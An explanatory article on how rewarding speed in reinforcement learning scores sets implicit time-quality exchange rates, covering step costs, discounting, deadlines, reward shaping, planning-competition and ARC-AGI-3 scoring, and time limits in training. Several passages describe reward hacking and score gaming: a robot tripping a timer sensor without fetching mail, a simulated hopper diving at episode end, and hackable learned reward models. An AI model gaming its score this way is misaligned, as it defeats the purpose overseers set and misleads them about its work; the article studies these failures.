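# Scoring speed against quality, and how it shapes what learning agents do

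## What it means to score speed, and how a score shapes a strategy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Many of these scores count time. A robot may lose a fraction of a point for every second it spends on an errand, and a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, may score lower for a long answer than for an equally correct short one. A learner is under speed pressure when any feature of its score or training set-up makes the faster of two equally good answers worth more. Such a feature also sets an exchange rate between time and quality, even if the designer never worked one out, and the learner adapts its strategy to that rate. This can make the learner more efficient, but it can also lead it to skip part of the job.

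### The delivery robot

The textbook section *12.2 One-Off Decisions* contains a small example that can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A robot in an office building has to fetch the mail. On the short route, it may slip off course and fall down the stairs. The long route is much slower, but accidents there are rare. The robot can also wear pads, which reduce the damage from a fall without changing the chance of one, but they add weight.

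The robot is the agent, and the building is its environment. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment (robot at the junction, pads on, mail not yet collected), and an action is anything the agent can do there, such as turning left. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that can be positive, zero or negative. One complete trip is an episode, and the total reward over the trip is its return. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. It may involve chance, as in "at the junction, take the short way seven times in ten". OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to these terms, notes that people also call an episode a trajectory or a rollout. When the agent is a language model, the usual word is "rollout", meaning one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the model during training.

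The textbook puts the chance of an accident at 0.2 on the short way and 0.01 on the long way, and gives each possible outcome a value between 0 and 100.

| Route | Pads | Value if no accident | Value if accident | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | yes | 95 | 35 | 83 |
| Short | no | 100 | 3 | 80.6 |
| Long | no | 80 | 0 | 79.2 |
| Long | yes | 75 | 30 | 74.55 |

The last column gives the average score, with each ending weighted by its probability. For the short way without pads, that is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 3 = 80.6. The best policy is to put on the pads and go the short way.

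Without the pads, the short way still wins, but only just. The result depends on the penalty for slowness, which is the 20-point gap between a clean quick trip (100) and a clean slow one (80). If that gap were 18 points, the long way would have an expected return of about 81.2 and would be the better choice, even though the stairs would be just as dangerous. The switch comes at a gap of roughly 18.6 points.

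The University of Waterloo's *The mail delivery robot*, a classroom version, has rounder numbers. Without pads, a quick safe trip scores 10, a slow one 6 and severe damage 0. The long way is always safe, while the short way brings an accident with probability q. The short way therefore scores 10 × (1 − q) on average, which beats 6 whenever q is below 0.4. So a robot that wrecks itself on 39 trips in 100 outscores, on average, one that takes the long way and always arrives intact. This might well surprise someone who chose 10 and 6 to mean that quick is somewhat better than slow.

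### From a score to a strategy

The textbook derives the best policy from known probabilities. A learning agent usually doesn't know these probabilities, so it has to find a good policy by acting. OpenAI's *Part 3* explains the standard method, the policy gradient. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the training procedure records each episode's return. The procedure then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the actions in high-return episodes more likely.

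Two refinements improve this procedure. It credits an action only for rewards that come after it, since the action cannot have caused earlier ones. It also subtracts a baseline from the return, usually the agent's average return from that state. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse than usual an attempt turned out.

For language models there is a simpler way to get the baseline. *DeepSeekMath*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes several answers to the same question. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, answers that score above the group's average get a positive advantage and those below it a negative one. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on training a model to reason, the group had 16 answers, and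 the advantage of each was

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

The same arithmetic works for the robot. Suppose it has no pads, starts out choosing its way by a coin toss, and goes each way five times in a batch of ten trips. Four of the short trips succeed and one ends in a fall down the stairs. All the long trips succeed. The average return is 80.3. Each clean short trip is 19.7 above the average, the fall is 77.3 below it, and each long trip is 0.3 below it. These differences add up to +1.5 for the short way and −1.5 for the long way, so the short way becomes slightly more likely. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the update but not its direction.) With two falls in the batch instead of one, the sums would be −47 and +47, and the long way would become more likely. Over many batches such luck averages out, and the policy moves toward the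 short way because its expected return is 1.4 points higher (80.6 against 79.2).

A small difference in score can make a large difference in behaviour. If the short way leads by 1.4 points, training keeps pushing the policy towards it for as long as the lead exists. Unless something else in the training holds it back, the robot ends up going the short way almost every time, rather than 51 times in a hundred.

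This calculation doesn't include the designer's intentions. If he thinks that one fall in five is unacceptable, that belongs in the value of a fall, which the table has already set. The textbook makes a similar point about aircraft maintenance, where the calculation often uses the company's profit, with accidents as one of the costs, although one may hope that the aim is to minimise accidents.

The effect of a single number on a policy is easiest to see in a slightly larger world. Gao (2021), in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, puts a robot on a grid of three rows and four columns with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. The robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and veers to either side with probability 0.1 each. Every other square carries the same small reward, −0.04 in the main example, because reaching a square takes time and energy. At −0.04, the best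 policy takes the long way round to avoid the −1 exit. Between −0.0221 and zero, it takes no risk at all, even if that means bumping into a wall many times. Between −0.4278 and −0.0850, the robot takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and accepts some risk of falling into the −1 exit. Below −1.6284, it generally heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the −1. If the reward per step is positive, it never leaves. Only the reward per step changes across these cases, and the designer presumably still wants the robot to reach the +1 exit.

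*DeepSeek-R1* shows what can happen when a score does not penalise slowness. Training for its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rewarded only correct answers and the right format. During training, the model's responses grew steadily longer, while its accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had taught it to write at length, but longer reasoning went with correct answers, so training made longer reasoning more likely. Answers were capped at 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and DeepSeek reports that both length and accuracy jumped when it doubled this cap late in training. Such a cap is a crude form of speed pressure, and this one seems to have been limiting the model's accuracy.

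### Four clocks

"Faster" means nothing until someone chooses a clock, and there are at least four to choose from.

- **Steps in the environment.** The score counts actions, as in Gao's grid. The world waits while the agent computes, so thinking costs nothing.
- **Elapsed time.** The score counts seconds, whatever fills them.
- **Tokens or computation.** The score counts the work the agent does to reach its answer.
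- **The running time of a program that the agent produces.** The agent may spend an hour writing code that finishes in a millisecond, and only the millisecond counts.

If the delivery robot stands at the junction for a minute working out which way to go, its step count does not change, its elapsed time grows by a minute, and its computation grows by the amount it did while standing there. The remaining clock applies only if the robot's job is to write something, such as a route-planning program for other robots.

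*Realtime-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can handle situations that change while they respond, runs its tasks under three protocols that match the first three clocks fairly well. Under the paused clock, the environment freezes while the model generates text. Under the wall clock, the environment advances by the time the model actually takes, which also depends on the machines that serve the model. Under the token clock, it advances by a fixed amount per token. If the rate is κ tokens per simulated second, a model that writes n tokens before it acts is n/κ seconds late. At 100 tokens per second, 500 tokens of deliberation would delay the action by five seconds, and the model would miss whatever happened in that time.

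Tokens are a fair substitute for seconds if the time per token is steady. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) treats the two as separate measures joined by a conversion rate in seconds per token. On a single service, that rate can be very steady. In experiments on DeepSeek's own interface, reported in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), running time was nearly linear in token count, at about 0.047 seconds per token plus a fixed amount. Token counts accounted for 99.9% of the variation in running time.

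A system that writes fewer tokens can still take longer than one that works differently, especially when tools are involved. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared several ways of running the same model on the same problems. On competition mathematics with the model Qwen3.5-27B, an agent program called OpenCode wrote 24.6% fewer tokens than the model did when answering directly, yet took 49.6% longer. With another model and a set of science questions, one agent program wrote more and finished sooner. The measured times include running tools and scheduling jobs, which token counts leave out.

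Scoring one measure of speed therefore puts no direct pressure on the others. A model that loses points for each token could, in principle, learn to hand its work to slow tools. *AlphaDiana* measured finished systems and did not train any under such a penalty, so it doesn't show that this happens, only that the opportunity exists.

### Why score speed at all

In some tasks, the quality of a decision can't be judged apart from its timing. A car approaching a pedestrian has to brake immediately, and a perfect analysis of the scene that arrives two seconds later is worthless. A score for such a task should rank a rough answer in time above an exact one that comes too late.

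In other cases speed stands in for something else. Often this is the resources used, as with Gao's time and energy, or with a company that pays for every token its model writes. It may also be competence, on the assumption that whoever solves a problem quickly understands it better, as in a timed exam. Or the designer may only want to prevent idleness. A robot in a maze that gets +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise has the same return after ten steps as after ten thousand, so the score doesn't discourage wandering. Designers commonly fix this by taking off a point for every step. The designer probably doesn't care whether the robot needs ten steps or twelve, but twelve now scores two points lower, the same difference as between 10,000 steps and 10,002.

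We should judge the same behaviour differently depending on which of the two kinds of reason lies behind the score. Suppose the people in the delivery robot's building need their mail early. Then the 20 points between a quick and a slow trip reflect a real preference, and they might accept one fall in five trips to get their mail sooner. Now suppose they are in no hurry, and somebody added the 20 points only to keep the robot from dawdling in the corridors. The robot learns the same policy and falls down the stairs just as often, but nobody needed the time it saves.

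### Efficiency or omitted work

Speed pressure can lead to three outcomes that look much alike from outside. Satisficing is stopping at an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The robot satisfices when it takes a corridor that has been clear all week and does not scout for one that might save five seconds. A shortcut is a quicker procedure that omits work the task needs and fails on cases the full procedure handles. The robot takes a shortcut when it grabs whatever is in the tray without reading the address, so it brings the wrong mail if the tray holds somebody else's letters. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose the score was meant to measure. If the timer stops when the robot trips a sensor at the mail-room door, a reward-hacking robot trips the sensor and comes back with no mail.

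The short route past the stairs is not a shortcut as the term is used here, because it still completes the whole delivery and the score already counts the falls. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the numbers in the table.

Reward hacking is a practical worry for the people who train these systems. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models (neural networks that estimate how good an answer is) when training on reasoning tasks, because it had seen that they are susceptible to hacking in large training runs. It used fixed rules instead, such as comparing the final answer with the known solution or running the code against tests. Fixed rules are harder to fool, but it can still happen, as with the door sensor.

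Real cases are often harder to sort than the robot's, and the later discussion of programs scored by their running time sets out a test for them. The score doesn't distinguish between cases, because the robot finishes early and gains whether it skips a needless search, the address or the mail. When does rewarding speed lead to efficiency rather than omitted work?

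## Five ways to reward speed and the exchange rate each one sets

Designers have five common ways to reward speed: discount late rewards, subtract points for each step, score the reward earned per unit of time, set a deadline, or reward speed only when the answer is correct. Each trades off time against quality differently, so an agent that works carefully under one may guess under another.

### One task and three methods

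Suppose an agent has three ways to answer questions with four options each. A guess takes one step and is right a quarter of the time. The fast method takes 10 steps and is right 70% of the time. The slow method takes 60 steps and is always right. Quality, written q, is the chance of a right answer, and t is the number of steps. Without speed pressure, the slow method is best. For each way of scoring, we can work out when a quick answer, with quality q₁ after t₁ steps, beats a better but later one, with quality q₂ after t₂ steps.

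Under discounting, the value of an answer shrinks by the same percentage with every step of delay. An answer at time t is worth γᵗ × q, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The quick answer wins when γ^t₁ × q₁ is larger than γ^t₂ × q₂, which works out as

γ < (q₁ ÷ q₂)^(1 ÷ (t₂ − t₁)).

For fast against slow, this is the 50th root of 0.7, or about 0.993. For the guess against fast, it is the 9th root of (0.25 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.892.

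Designers sometimes discount for reasons other than speed. Gao gives two everyday reasons: we prefer to get the same reward sooner, and a later reward may never arrive (a γ of 0.9 could stand for a 10% chance of not reaching the next state). She also gives a mathematical reason, that discounting keeps the total finite when a task has no fixed end, so that we can compare policies. Discounting for the mathematical reason still rewards speed. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the fast method scores 0.63 and the slow method, which is always right, scores 0.55, so this setting is enough to rule out the slow method.

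A step cost takes a fixed amount c off the return for every step, so the score is q − ct. The quick answer wins when

c > (q₂ − q₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁).

The right-hand side is the quality gained per extra step. Switching from the fast method to the slow one adds 0.3 of quality over 50 extra steps, or 0.006 per step. Switching from the guess to the fast method adds 0.45 over 9 extra steps, or 0.05 per step. The agent takes the extra steps as long as this gain exceeds the penalty per step. If the penalty is above 0.25 per step, even the guess has a negative net reward, so an agent that is free to do nothing will do nothing.

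The reward rate is the average reward per unit of time, and it suits an agent that faces one task after another. (As Gao points out, averaging over endless time gives zero if the total reward is finite.) If w is the wait between finishing one task and starting the next, each method earns q ÷ (t + w) per step. Comparing two methods and solving for w gives

w < (q₁t₂ − q₂t₁) ÷ (q₂ − q₁).

The fast option beats the slow one when the wait before the next question is under about 107 steps, and guessing beats the fast option when the wait is under 4. The wait matters because time spent on one question delays the next. When the wait is 1,000 steps, spending another 50 on an answer makes little difference. When there is no wait, the agent could use those 50 steps to make 50 guesses and get about a dozen right.

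At a wait of 107 steps, the fast and slow methods both earn about 0.006 per step, which is also the step penalty at which they tie. At a wait of 4 steps, the guess and the fast method both earn 0.05 per step, again equal to the step penalty at which they tie. Scoring by reward rate therefore acts like an implicit step penalty equal to what the agent could otherwise earn per step. The later discussion of satisficing covers where an agent should stop under such a score.

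With a hard deadline D, an answer scores q if it arrives by step D and zero afterwards, so extra steps matter only if they cross the deadline. The fast method beats the slow one when t₁ ≤ D < t₂, which here means any deadline from 10 to 59 steps. Below 10, only the guess arrives in time. Variation in the time a method takes can lower its score even when its average time meets the deadline. If the slow method takes 40 steps on half of the questions and 80 on the other half, its average is still 60, but under a deadline of 60 it scores only 0.5 and loses to the fast method.

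The remaining form is a gated speed reward, one that pays for speed only when the answer is correct. A simple version multiplies the reward for a correct answer by 1 − αt/T, where T is a reference time (60 steps here) and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the reward depends on speed. At α = 0.5, a right answer at step 60 earns half as much as an instant one. A wrong answer earns nothing at any speed. The expected score is q × (1 − αt/T), and the quick answer wins when

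α > T(q₂ − q₁) ÷ (q₂t₂ − q₁t₁).

For fast against slow, this is 18 ÷ 53, or about 0.34. For the guess against fast, it is 27 ÷ 6.75, or 4, so the guess never wins while α stays within its range. Developers of language models use related formulas to penalise long answers.

### Where the best method changes

| Form | Expected score | Fast overtakes slow when | Guess overtakes fast when |
|---|---|---|---|
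| Discounting | γᵗ × q | γ is below about 0.993 | γ is below about 0.892 |
| Step cost | q − ct | c is above 0.006 | c is above 0.05 |
| Reward rate | q ÷ (t + w) | w is below about 107 | w is below 4 |
| Hard deadline | q if t ≤ D, otherwise 0 | D is below 60 | D is below 10 |
| Gated multiplier | q × (1 − αt/60) | α is above about 0.34 | never, for α up to 1 |

The agent's behaviour changes abruptly at these thresholds. At a step cost of 0.0059, the slow method scores 0.646 and the fast one 0.641. At 0.0061, the slow method scores 0.634 and the fast one 0.639. This increase of 0.0002 raises the best policy's wrong answers from none to three in ten. The change is hard to notice from the score alone, because the best available return falls by less than 0.01.

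An agent with many methods to choose from may move more gradually, but some methods will never be worth using. Suppose it also had a medium method that takes 30 steps and is right 75% of the time. The first 20 extra steps would add 0.05 of quality, and the next 30 would add another 0.25. Any step cost low enough to make the first 20 worthwhile also makes the next 30 worthwhile, so the agent chooses either the fast method or the slow one. The same is true of discounting, the reward rate and the gated multiplier. Only a deadline between 30 and 59 steps makes the medium method the best choice.

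The thresholds also depend on the task. Suppose the designer sets a step penalty of 0.003, half the threshold in the table, and the agent also gets some easier and some harder questions. The fast method is right 90% of the time on the easier questions but only 30% of the time on the harder ones, where the slow method needs 600 steps.

| Task | Fast overtakes slow at a step cost of | Score of fast at 0.003 | Score of slow at 0.003 |
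|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.002 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Original | 0.006 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Harder | 0.0012 | 0.27 | −0.80 |

The agent uses the fast method on easy and hard questions and the slow method on middling ones. On the hard questions, it is now wrong seven times in ten. Difficulty shifts the threshold in both directions, because a harder question makes the fast method less accurate, which favours the slow method, but also makes the slow method take longer, which favours the fast one. As with the mail robot, hurrying on the hard questions makes sense if the 0.003 penalty matches the real harm of each extra step, but not if the designer only wanted to discourage needless delay.

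One remedy is to measure time relative to what each task needs, which requires knowing how long each task should take. If the gated multiplier uses a T of 600 on the hard questions and 60 on the others, the fast method overtakes the slow one at an α of 0.12 on the easy task, 0.34 on the original and 0.70 on the hard one. The worse the fast method does on a task, the more pressure it now takes to make the agent use it.

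Gating makes guessing less attractive but leaves the slow method slightly worse off relative to the fast one, compared with adding a bonus of α × (1 − t/60) to q for any answer. The ungated bonus amounts to a step cost of α/60, so fast overtakes slow above an α of 0.36 and the guess overtakes fast above 3. With gating, those thresholds are 0.34 and 4. The slow method is always right, so it loses part of its reward to lateness every time, while the fast method does so only on the 70% of questions it gets right.

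Gating makes a larger difference when a question is so hard that the agent may score more by giving up. For example, if the slow method succeeds 30% of the time and nothing else works, the ungated bonus makes a blank answer after one step score more on average than the slow method once α exceeds about 0.31. With gating, a blank answer always scores zero. But if a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, it scores more on average than the slow method once α exceeds 0.17, even with gating.

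### Why a constant step cost is not neutral

A step penalty that is the same in every state and for every action can still change the ranking of policies if episodes differ in length. If every episode lasted 60 steps, a penalty of 0.01 per step would lower every return by 0.6 and leave the ranking unchanged. But the three methods here end after 1, 10 and 60 steps, so they lose 0.01, 0.1 and 0.6. The agent can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode sooner, even with a wrong answer. A constant positive reward per step instead encourages longer episodes, as with Gao's robot that never left its grid. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policies are best.

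Designers often add smaller rewards on the way to a goal just to help the agent learn, a practice called reward shaping. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it first gets there. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out how to add these smaller rewards without changing the best policy.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the difficulty with a bicycle that gets a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for each step. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1, and the bicycle earns more by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had the same problem when they rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for driving towards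 its goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The solution is to charge for lost progress at the rate at which the score pays for progress. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

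F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Klassen's example, where γ is 1, each step forward raises the potential by 3 and each step back lowers it by 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, the same as without the shaping.

When γ is 1, the extra rewards along any path add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first, because the potentials in between cancel. If the end state has a potential of zero, every route from the same start receives the same total, however long it is. The general proof uses the value of an action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this value from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) depends only on the state, the values of all actions available there drop equally, and the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for every policy, so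 shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

We can turn a step penalty into a potential-based reward by letting the potential fall by 0.01 with each step and return to zero when the episode ends. This makes the potential depend on time, an extension that Devlin and Kudenko presented in 2012, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*. The slow method loses 0.01 on each of its first 59 steps and gets the total of 0.59 back on its last step. The fast method loses 0.09 and gets 0.09 back. The agent still receives penalties along the way, but it gains nothing by stopping early.

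So potential-based shaping can neither add a preference for speed that the original score lacks nor remove one that it contains. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning algorithms, adding the shaping rewards produces the same updates as starting the learner with value estimates based on the potential. Shaping works like an initial guess about which states are promising, which experience then corrects. It doesn't change which policies are best, but a learner with too little training may still end up with a bad one.

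Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. *Reward Shaping* explains that, under an assumption about how the environment can behave, no other kind of added reward preserves the best policies. A designer who only wants to keep the maze robot from wandering may still need to penalize time slightly, because shaping alone doesn't make a late escape worth less than an early one. A step cost far below the threshold is then sensible. At 0.0001 per step, a robot that wanders for 10,000 steps loses a full point, while the slow method in the running example loses only 0.006 and still wins comfortably.

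### Separate scores for speed and quality

Contest designers face the same choice in public. The International Planning Competition compares planners, which are programs that look for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A planner can find a poor plan quickly or spend longer finding a better one, and the organisers have mostly avoided setting an exchange rate between speed and plan quality.

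In the 2023 competition, as Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, describe it, the classical track had one contest for planners that guarantee the cheapest plan and two for planners that don't. The "satisficing" contest (a looser use of the word than the one here) gave each planner 30 minutes per task and scored C*/C, the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of the planner's own best plan. Time within the limit didn't count, which was already the rule in the International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema* for 2008. The "agile" contest, which the organisers had introduced in 2014, gave planners five minutes and ignored the cost of the plan. Solving a task within one second scored 1, and solving it in T seconds scored

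1 − log(T) ÷ log(300).

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the planner's time lowers the score by about 0.12 points, whether from one second to two or from 100 to 200. Taitler and colleagues explain that this accounts for the exponential growth in task difficulty.

Suppose three planners each find a valid plan. The first takes one second and its plan has four times the reference cost, the second takes 10 seconds and has 1.43 times the cost, and the third takes 60 seconds and matches the reference cost. Their qualities are 0.25, 0.7 and 1.0, as in the running example, and these are also their scores in the satisficing contest. In the agile contest they score 1.0, 0.60 and 0.28, which reverses the ranking. Spectators can see both rankings without anyone having to decide how many seconds a cheaper plan is worth.

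The two contests used the same tasks but had different winners. The score tables in *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) show that DecStar won the agile contest with 40.25 points but came eighth among the competitors in the satisficing one. Scorpion Maidu, joint winner of the satisficing contest with 71.86 points, came fifth in the agile one. Teams could enter a different version of their planner in each contest, so they could adapt it to each contest's rules, much as a learning agent adapts to its score.

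The differences were not very large, though. A planner called Fast Downward Stone Soup was runner-up in both contests, and LAMA, an older planner that the organisers ran for comparison, outscored every competitor in the agile contest and all but three in the satisficing one. Seipp and Segovia-Aguas (2023) report in *IPC 2023* that the speed and quality scores gave the same ranking in a separate track for planners that learn from examples, so they gave awards only for quality. Rewarding speed changes the winner only if some competitor is faster than the best planner but scores lower on quality.

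### A single score for both

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games for testing AI systems, combines the two in one number. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal of each game by acting in it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for each completed level as

(human actions ÷ AI actions)².

A level the AI does not complete scores zero, so this is a gated speed reward. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) traces the design to Success weighted by Path Length, a robot navigation measure that also rewards a short route only if the robot arrives.

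The human figure is the number of actions a middling first-time player needed, counting only players who completed the level. With the plain ratio, an AI that used twice as many actions would still get 50%, which the Foundation considered too generous. Squaring the ratio reduces that score to 25%. It also penalizes the first wasted actions most. If the human needed 10 actions, an AI loses 17 percentage points by using 11 instead of 10, but only about 2 by using 21 instead of 20.

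To save money, the Foundation also stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A success at that point would be worth only 4%, and the Foundation calls the effect on scores negligible. That seems right for the level itself. But the levels come in order and later ones count for more, so an AI stopped on the second of five levels also loses its chance at the last three, which carry 80% of the weight.

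At the other end, ARC Prize limits how much speed can raise a score. Otherwise, a player that discovers a two-action trick on a level where humans need 20 would get an enormous score. The maximum for a level is 115% according to the documentation and the paper's text, but the formula printed in the paper also squares the cap, which would make it 132%. On either reading, an AI gains nothing more once it uses about 13% fewer actions than the human. Another rule caps the score for a whole game according to the levels completed, so an AI that completes four of five levels can score at most 66.7%, however fast it is.

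Because the score is relative to a human action count, the best method depends on how many actions people needed. Suppose the three methods are single attempts at a level. If the human count is 60, the slow method scores 1.0 and the fast one scores 0.7 × 1.15, or about 0.8. If the human count is 30, the slow method scores 0.25 and the fast one still scores about 0.8. With the 115% cap, the slow method wins only when the human needed more than about 54 actions. This is the remedy for hard tasks described above, with the reference time taken from human performance.

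ARC Prize has already had to adjust this exchange rate. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the first baseline was the second-best human player, which let luck affect the score. On at least one level, an early choice that nobody could have judged in advance ruled out the shortest solution. ARC Prize moved the baseline to the median player and raised the cap from 100% to 115%. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player 14, an AI that used 20 would go from 25% to 49% without playing any differently. Over the whole benchmark, the effect was small, about half a percentage point.

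The score counts only actions, not the reasoning between them, and the results of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra suggest that more reasoning can raise it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the standard software that connects models to the games, the model scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at its highest. The run at the highest setting also cost less, about $26,000 against $38,000, perhaps because a model that understands a game makes fewer useless moves. More reasoning didn't always help, since the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, higher than at the low setting. With software that preserved its reasoning between moves, Astra reached 99.9%, and at the highest setting it used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, far beyond the point where the score stops rewarding speed.

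## Reinforcement learning experiments in which time changed the behaviour

The break-even formulas assume that we can list an agent's options and know how well each one works. In most experiments, the agent has to learn this by acting, so its behaviour depends on how the experimenters handle time during training as well as on the score. A trained agent may hurry because hurrying scores best, or because it learned a wrong estimate of the time available. These causes need different remedies, even though the resulting behaviour can look the same.

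### The grid world, square by square

Gao's grid world is a clean example of the first case because its policies are calculated exactly rather than learned, so any change in them comes from the score. The robot starts in the top left corner of the 3 × 4 grid. The +1 exit is in the bottom right corner, with the −1 exit directly above it, and a wall fills the second square of the middle row. One move in five veers to the side, so walking past the −1 exit is dangerous.

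Two squares in the top row are enough to tell the policies apart. From the third square, the quickest way to the +1 exit leads down past the −1 exit. The corner square is directly above the −1 exit.

| Reward per step | Best move from the third square | Best move from the corner |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0221 to 0 | left, the long way round | up, into the outer wall |
| −0.04 | left, the long way round | left |
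| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | down, past the −1 exit | left |
| below −1.6284 | right, towards the −1 exit | down, into the −1 exit |

The only way to leave the corner without risk is to push against the outer wall. A robot that pushes up stays where it is nine times in ten and slips left one time in ten, so it needs ten tries on average, but it can never slip down into the −1 exit. A robot that heads left usually gets away at once, but each try has a 10% chance of dropping it into that exit. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, ten tries lose 0.4, so pushing up has an expected return of about 0.21, against 0.39 for heading left. The two options tie at a penalty of about 0.022, and below that pushing up is better.

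The choice at the third square is also close. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, Gao's calculation gives 0.651 for going left and 0.632 for going down, even though the left route takes seven moves and the direct route down takes only three. Once the penalty reaches 0.085 per step, the added safety of going left no longer makes up for the four extra moves.

When the penalty per step is largest, the robot heads for the nearest exit, even if that exit is worth −1. From the start, the −1 exit is four moves away and the +1 exit is five. If every move went as intended, taking the nearer exit would save one step and lose two points, so the penalty would have to exceed 2 points per step to make it the better choice. Because moves sometimes slip, a penalty of 1.63 is enough. More training would not help this robot, since it already has the best policy for its score.

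### The end of an episode

Most reinforcement learning experiments cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) studied how this affects the agent in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. In their simplest example, the Last Moment problem, the agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it loses a point for every step it spends there. The best policy is to stay in A until the last step and then jump. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left cannot learn this policy, so its best option is never to jump.

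Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars problem has a more realistic choice. The agent drives a car in a slow queue and gets a reward of 1 for reaching an exit nine slots ahead. There are no other rewards or penalties. Staying in the queue is safe and moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a collision 10% of the time, which ends the episode. The paper does not state what happens in the remaining 10% of cases. If we assume the car stays where it is, we can work out the best move near the exit.

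Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. With one step left, the agent should overtake, because overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and staying in the queue with probability 0.5. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first. That succeeds half the time, and otherwise the agent can still overtake on the last step, so its overall chance of success is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. If it overtakes first, it succeeds 80% of the time and gets a second try only in the 10% of cases where the car has not moved, so its overall chance is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

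| Slots to the exit | Steps left | Chance of success, safe move first | Chance of success, dangerous move first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

With unlimited time, a car that stays in the queue always reaches its destination, so only the deadline makes overtaking worthwhile. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this problem with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. The agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to choose between the two moves according to the time and distance left. Agents without that input learned fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves, and these mixtures differed between training runs.

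The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In 300-step episodes, the version that was given the remaining time hopped normally until just before the end, then threw itself forward. This gained some distance, and the episode ended before the resulting fall could reduce its reward. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The dive is good technique in a race, but it is a failure if the designer wanted a robot that keeps hopping, and the score doesn't penalise it.

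### A training limit that is not part of the task

Experimenters sometimes stop each episode at a time limit that isn't part of the task, only so that the agent can start again from somewhere else and see more of its environment. The agent may then learn to behave as if nothing came after the limit.

Pardo and colleagues demonstrated this with the Two-Goal Gridworld. One corner is worth 50 points and the opposite corner 20, each move loses 1 point, standing still loses nothing, and every episode stops after three steps. An agent trained in the standard way always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there. That policy is wrong whether or not the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent should stand still when both goals are out of reach. If it isn't, the agent should go for the 50-point goal. An agent one move from the 20-point goal would score 19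 points there, but it would score more at the 50-point goal even if that were 30 moves away (ignoring the small discount).

The mistake comes from the way the agent estimates values. Many algorithms estimate the value of a square from the reward for leaving it plus the estimated value of the next square, which researchers call bootstrapping. At the end of an episode there is no next square, so the update uses the reward alone. An agent without a clock can't tell a square with three steps left from the same square with one step left, so it averages the two kinds of update. For squares that are not next to a goal, Pardo and colleagues work out this average as

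v = 2/3 × (−1 + 0.99 × value of the best neighbouring square) + 1/3 × (−1).

A square next to the 50-point goal has a value of 49. The formula gives about 31 for a square two moves away, 20 for three moves and 12 for four. But an agent four moves away can't reach the goal in a three-step episode. If it sets out anyway, it loses three points, whereas it would lose none by standing still.

There are two remedies. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. In the gridworld, it then went for the closest goal when it had time and otherwise stood still. If the limit is only a convenience of training, the algorithm should go on bootstrapping past the cutoff. The target for each update becomes

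- the reward alone, if the task itself has ended;
- the reward + γ × the estimated value of the next state, in all other cases, including when the time runs out.

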